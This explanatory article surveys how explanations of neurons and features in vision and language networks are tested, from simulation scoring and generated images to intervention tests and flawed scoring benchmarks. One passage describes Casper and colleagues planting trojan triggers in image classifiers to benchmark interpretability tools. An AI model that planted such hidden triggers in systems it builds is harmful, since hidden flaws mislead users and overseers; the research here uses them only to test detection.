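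In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did something similar in macaque monkeys, in V4, an intermediate visual area. They fitted the internal activations of an image classifier to their recordings and used the fitted model to design new images. On average, these images raised the activity of the targeted sites about 40% above the level natural images produced. They also had some success in activating one site while keeping its neighbours' activity low, which is harder because the image must avoid everything the neighbours respond to.

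In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues searched for images that strongly activate a neuron, without using a model of the neuron. They showed macaques images from a generator and recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. A genetic algorithm then combined the generator's input codes for the images that activated a neuron most to produce the next set. The evolved images often activated a neuron more than any of the natural images tested. Some resembled faces or bodies, and others resembled no familiar object.

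The mouse and V4 experiments used a model to search for images and then measured how an animal's neurons responded to them, a test that work on artificial networks usually lacks. When a program maximizes a unit in InceptionV1 and then measures the same unit, a high activation shows only that the search worked. If an image had merely exploited a quirk of the model, as adversarial noise does, the real neuron would probably not have responded to it. The experiment by Ponce and colleagues doesn't provide this test, because its search used the neuron's own responses, but it shows that the neuron could respond more strongly than it had to the natural images.

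A strong response in a living neuron, as in an artificial unit, is only one point in its behaviour. The evolved images are also limited to what the generator can produce, and an animal can view far fewer images in a session than a computer can process.

The 2026 study of high-low frequency cells in mice and the one by Karantzas and colleagues in monkeys looked beyond each neuron's strongest response, and both found regularities that a single best image could not have shown. Some other recent studies, including the one that used TRIBE v2, report only the responses that a computer model of the brain predicts. Their images may be good hypotheses about the brain, but they lack the measurements from living brains that made the 2019 results convincing.

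## How can an explanation be scored when it cites no particular input?

An attribution is about one input, so researchers can test it by changing that input, for example by covering the part it marks as important. A neuron label such as "wheel rims" is about every possible image, and nobody can check them all, so its score depends on which images researchers choose for the test.

Suppose a unit fires for 1,000 of 10,000 photographs. The 100 that activate it most, the top 1% of the collection, all show clocks, but only 90 of the other 900 that activate it do. The label "clocks" is therefore right for all of the top 1%, but for only 190 of the 1,000 photographs that activate the unit, or 19%. Neither test includes photographs of clocks that don't activate the unit. If there are 1,000 of these, the unit fires for only 190 of 1,190 photographs of clocks, or 16%.

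Of these tests, the one that makes explanations look best is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the explanation fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation.

### Predicting activations on unseen text

If an explanation is good, someone who knows only the explanation should be able to predict the neuron's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test and applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method, called simulation scoring, has three steps:

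1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and other passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

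r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²]

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad. The table shows five invented activations, two sets of words that could produce them, and what this explanation predicts for each word.

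| Real activation | First set | Prediction | Second set | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | "stop" in "don't stop" | 1 | "stop" in "don't stop" | 1 |
| 7 | "stop" in "won't stop" | 1 | "stop" in "won't stop" | 1 |
| 0 | "and" | 0 | "stop" in "bus stop" | 1 |
| 0 | "table" | 0 | "stop" in "stop sign" | 1 |
| 0 | "green" | 0 | "green" | 0 |

In the first set, the activations average 3.2 and the predictions 0.4. The top of the fraction is 9.6 and the bottom is √(78.8 × 1.2) ≈ 9.72, so the broad explanation scores 0.99. In the second set, it scores 3.2 / √(78.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.40. The accurate explanation, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", scores 0.99 on both sets, so only the second set shows that the broad one is worse.

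Recall and precision are standard measures of this kind of error. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the unit. The broad explanation has perfect recall but low precision. "*Stop* after *don't*" would have perfect precision but miss every "won't stop". EleutherAI warns that simulation scoring is biased toward recall. One reason is that researchers usually take half the passages from those that activate the neuron most and choose the other half at random. Random text rarely contains the word "stop", so the test resembles the first set.

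According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even the high scores overstated how accurate the explanations were. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept, and on no others. For the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained, the paper found a precision of only 0.64, meaning that when an explanation implied an input would activate the neuron, it was wrong about a third of the time.

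Choosing all the passages at random would not solve the problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither, and such a sample can't show whether an explanation of the feature is right. Including strongly activating passages ensures that there are activations to predict, but if those passages all mention Los Angeles, the test won't check whether the explanation covers Socrates.

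A better test would also include near misses, such as "bus stop", but someone has to think of them. OpenAI reports that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them.

OpenAI also acknowledges that an explanation with a high score may describe only a correlation, and so may fail on unfamiliar text. The score also doesn't show what the neuron does for the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops would get the same simulation score whether the network uses it to signal that the next word needs a capital letter or to count sentences.

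### Generating images from a label

For a vision network, a researcher can turn the label into new test data. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the labeled concept. It then runs the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and compares the unit's activations on the two sets.

The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one generated picture and one control photograph in which the generated picture activates the unit more. If two generated pictures have activations of 3 and 5, and three control photographs have 0, 1 and 4, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless label should score about 0.5. The mean activation difference, or MAD, is the average activation for the generated pictures minus the average for the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. In this example, the MAD is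 (4 − 1.67) / 2.08 ≈ 1.1.

Kopf and colleagues first tested the method on category outputs, whose correct labels are known. On four classifiers, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three programs that generate labels, using 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, labels from INVERT scored 0.96, those from CLIP-Dissect 0.95, and those from MILAN 0.44. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by their AUC.

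A low score for MILAN may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN tends to write labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. This matters most for the units that the Circuits researchers understood best. Scores for every labelling method fell in lower layers, where units respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words. Given the prompt "a curve at 30 degrees with a radius of 60 pixels", a text-to-image model would probably not draw one reliably, even if the prompt described a unit perfectly.

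Generated pictures also contain things not covered by the label. If the pictures of huskies include snow and the unit responds to snow, the label "husky" will score well. Generating pictures of huskies in many different settings, or adding "snow without dogs" as a competing label, could reduce this problem.

The method is also biased toward labels that are too specific. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it about as strongly as pictures of mixed breeds. "Poodle" and "dog" then get similar scores, because the test doesn't penalize a label for the dogs it leaves out.

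### Replacing the human judge

People can judge labels that image generators can't draw, but their ratings are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper way to collect ratings that also covers weaker activations. Its supplement describes a study in which three people rated each of 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per explanation. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20–25%. At that price, rating one explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's neurons would cost about $676,000.

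Human answers can also serve as training data for an automatic judge. Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses from their 2023 experiment partly for this purpose. They tested whether people's accuracy on a unit was related to how concentrated its activation was in one part of the image, or to how rarely it fired, and found no meaningful relationship with either. Colin and colleagues later found that concentration did matter, but they compared whole networks, not units within a network.

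*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP for scoring. Its program collects the images that most activate a unit, crops them to the relevant area, and uses CLIP to convert each one into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. From these lists, the program calculates how clear the unit's concept is, whether the unit seems to have several meanings, and whether other units duplicate it.

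The calculation is fast enough for a whole network, but it has the same weaknesses as top examples. In the clock example, CLIP would rate the top 100 photographs as perfectly coherent, although most of the photographs that activate the unit show something else. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT also had coherent top examples. A high clarity score is therefore better evidence that a unit would be easy to label than that any particular label is right.

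### Finding flaws planted in advance

For most units inside a network, nobody knows the right label, so an automatic judge and a human judge can agree and both be wrong. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created cases with known answers by planting trojans in image classifiers. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. For instance, someone could train a classifier to label any photograph with a small smiley face on it as a bullfrog. They then tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover the triggers.

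This is a good test of whether a synthesized image can reveal something a dataset can't. Ordinary photographs don't contain the trigger, so the top examples for "bullfrog" would show only bullfrogs. A search for the image that maximizes the bullfrog score might find the smiley face. Casper and colleagues argue that interpretability tools have found few previously unknown bugs partly because so many of the tools analyse a network's behaviour on a particular dataset.

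Casper and colleagues' benchmark has 12 planted trojans of three types. A preliminary test of 16 attribution tools showed that the benchmark was difficult, and the researchers then used it to compare seven methods that synthesize features. A method that misses a planted trojan has clearly failed at the task. Success is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose triggers that people can recognize and describe, and a flaw that arises in ordinary training may have no such simple description. The test also concerns the network's outputs, so a tool could find every trojan and still describe the units inside the network badly.

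### Intervening on a feature

A researcher can also change a unit or feature directly and observe what happens. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse-autoencoder features in vision transformers. Two features may fire on the same spots of the same birds, with nearly identical top examples and heatmaps, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

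The method strengthens or weakens one feature in the patches where it is most active. If h is a patch's list of numbers, z is the feature's activation and w is its direction, the new list is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder then turns the patches back into an image. If the spots on a bird become denser as γ increases, the feature probably tracks density.

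To test whether these images help, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each collection of images and five pairs of unseen photographs for each feature. The two photographs in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the one with the higher activation, as people had done in earlier experiments. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the model's accuracy for DINOv3 features on bird photographs and on ImageNet.

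| Evidence given to the model | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating photographs and interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All photographs and interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The interventions helped a little with birds but reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Weakly activating photographs, which are much easier to obtain, helped more in both cases. Verbal descriptions did worst on birds, even though the same model had written them. They evidently leave out some of what the photographs show.

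The pairs are a good solution to part of the problem of choosing inputs, because two images of similar birds that produce different activations are the visual equivalent of "don't stop" and "bus stop". But the task is still to predict activations, not the effects of the interventions, which are part of the explanation. The decoder may also add details of its own to the images, as other learned priors do.

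*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested explanations by the effects of interventions. It treated an explanation as the claim that the network uses the neuron to carry a concept. For example, if a neuron carries the year mentioned in a sentence, replacing its activation with one from a sentence about another year should change the model's answer to match that year. Explanations with high simulation scores could fail this test. Predicting the result of a weight edit, as the Circuits researchers did for dog heads, tests a similar claim about a larger part of the network.

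### Do the scores measure the explanation?

Researchers use so many scores that they need a way to tell which ones are reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most scores in the literature compare the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a record of which inputs contain the concept. This shared form let them test 18 metrics in the same way.

Their simplest example has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that detects pets fires for the dogs and the cat. The table shows recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

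| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right label.

The researchers turned this into two general tests. The missing labels test starts with a correct explanation and randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, which makes the explanation too specific. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes the explanation too broad. A reliable metric should score both altered versions lower than the original, and it passes if it does so for more than 90% of units, including simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

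Only five metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and AUPRC, which summarizes precision at different levels of recall. Most failures occurred because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires for 10 of 10,000 images, and an overly broad explanation covers those 10 and 10 others. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, but IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

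The simulation score is a correlation, which passes only when the inputs are a random sample. With the usual mixture of top and random inputs, it detected the extra labels for only about 60% of real units, for the reason the "stop" example illustrates. On units whose correct labels are known, ordinary correlation was the best metric at ranking correct explanations above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for correlation on the mixture.

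Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the generated pictures. CoSy counts only those pictures as examples of the concept, although the control photographs may contain it too, so many labels are missing. A metric sensitive to missing labels would therefore lower the scores of correct explanations. They suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on existing photographs, then combining the two.

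Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, because they only remove labels from a concept or add them at random, whereas real concepts usually appear alongside others. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as horses, from ResNet50's activations. They then collected images without horses that it had misclassified as horses, and trained a second classifier to detect those instead. They did the same for 147 other concepts. On balanced tests of each concept against other images, the second classifiers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for those trained on the actual concepts. A classifier trained without any images of horses can therefore be labelled "horse" and score fairly well, probably because it detects fields, fences or other animals.

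The test data can also reveal the answer. In fuzzing, a test used by some newer methods, a language model judges whether an explanation describes the marked tokens in a passage. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 such tests on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features and their explanations. The passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long and centred on its strongest activation, so the ninth token was almost always marked, whereas in the other passages it almost never was.

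Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and on other passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages are placed at random instead, the rule's score falls to 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the language models' score. But another rule, which only counts the marks and doesn't depend on this reconstruction, scored 0.969.

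OpenAI's original simulation data had a similar flaw because they listed each neuron's most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages correlated with the real activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

None of this shows that the language models used the shortcuts. In the few cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely gave that answer. A scorer trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small scorer on the Neuronpedia passages, and its score fell by 63% on passages cut at random positions. The same network trained without any explanations reached 83% of the original score.

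Chen recommends publishing each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. On the randomly cut passages, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score depends on the content of the explanations.

Averaging scores over units can also hide poor explanations of the most active ones. Zhang and Wang found that a few sparse-autoencoder features account for much of the total activation and tend to be less interpretable than the rest. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often contribute about 8% of the activation on an input. An average that counts every feature equally would hardly change if all ten had meaningless explanations.

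### Which claims does each test reach?

A label can include claims about cause, range, exclusivity and use. Precision, the share of cases with the concept in which the unit fires, corresponds to range. Recall, the share of activations that the concept accounts for, corresponds to exclusivity.

| Test | Claims it can support |
|---|---|
| Simulation on unseen inputs | Range and exclusivity, for inputs like those in the sample |
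| Pictures generated from the label | Range, and cause if the pictures vary what surrounds the concept |
| Automatic clarity scores | None directly, since they don't test a particular label |
| Planted flaws | Cause, for the trigger; they also test whether a tool can discover a failure of exclusivity |
| Choosing between similar photographs | Range and exclusivity, among similar photographs |
| Changing a unit and predicting the network's answer | Use |

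Only the last test is about use, which no record of a unit's own responses can settle.

### Benchmark, user study or natural science

In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that their field had no agreed standards for judging its results. Researchers from machine learning tended to want a benchmark, while those who study how people use computers tended to want user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed a third model, natural science, in which researchers treat a network somewhat like an organism and make claims about it that evidence could prove wrong.

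Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made a similar demand but were more critical of existing work, including research on single neurons. They argued that this work relied too much on intuition, which had in some cases led to illusory progress. Intuition could suggest a hypothesis, but researchers had to state it clearly enough to test. For example, "rotating this arc by 90 degrees will silence the unit" would be clear enough because one measurement could refute it, while a picture full of curves and the remark that a unit "seems to like curves" would not.

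*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about the cause of a fault requires a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. It considers research on causes and mechanisms closer to this standard than other interpretability work, but still held back by structural limitations. Vague labels make the requirement for clear criteria especially hard to meet. If "curve" can also cover angles, spirals and the rims of cups, almost no activation counts as evidence against the label.

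Each approach has a different weakness. Benchmarks can compare labelling methods on thousands of units, too many for anyone to study one by one, but Chen's results show how easily a score can measure something else. User studies measure whether an explanation is helpful, but people can do well with a wrong one, for example by choosing a photograph by elimination. Testing falsifiable claims comes closest to showing whether an explanation is true, but each claim covers very little and may take months to test. It therefore makes sense to use benchmarks to choose a labelling method and specific predictions to check the labels that matter. The field has not settled on this combination. Barez, Wu and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms in *Understanding AI from the Inside* in November 2026, and they listed evaluation among the field's open problems.

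Treating interpretability as a natural science doesn't remove the problem of choosing inputs, because researchers can test a claim about all images only on the images they try. But Olah and colleagues point out that if a circuit is small enough, statements about its behaviour become mathematical questions. For example, the edge detector with weights of +1, 0 and −1 fires exactly when the left column of its patch is brighter in total than the right, and anyone can prove this for every possible patch without testing any. Nobody has a comparable proof for a curve detector several layers up. Olah and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to break down claims about a whole network into claims about circuits small enough to check.
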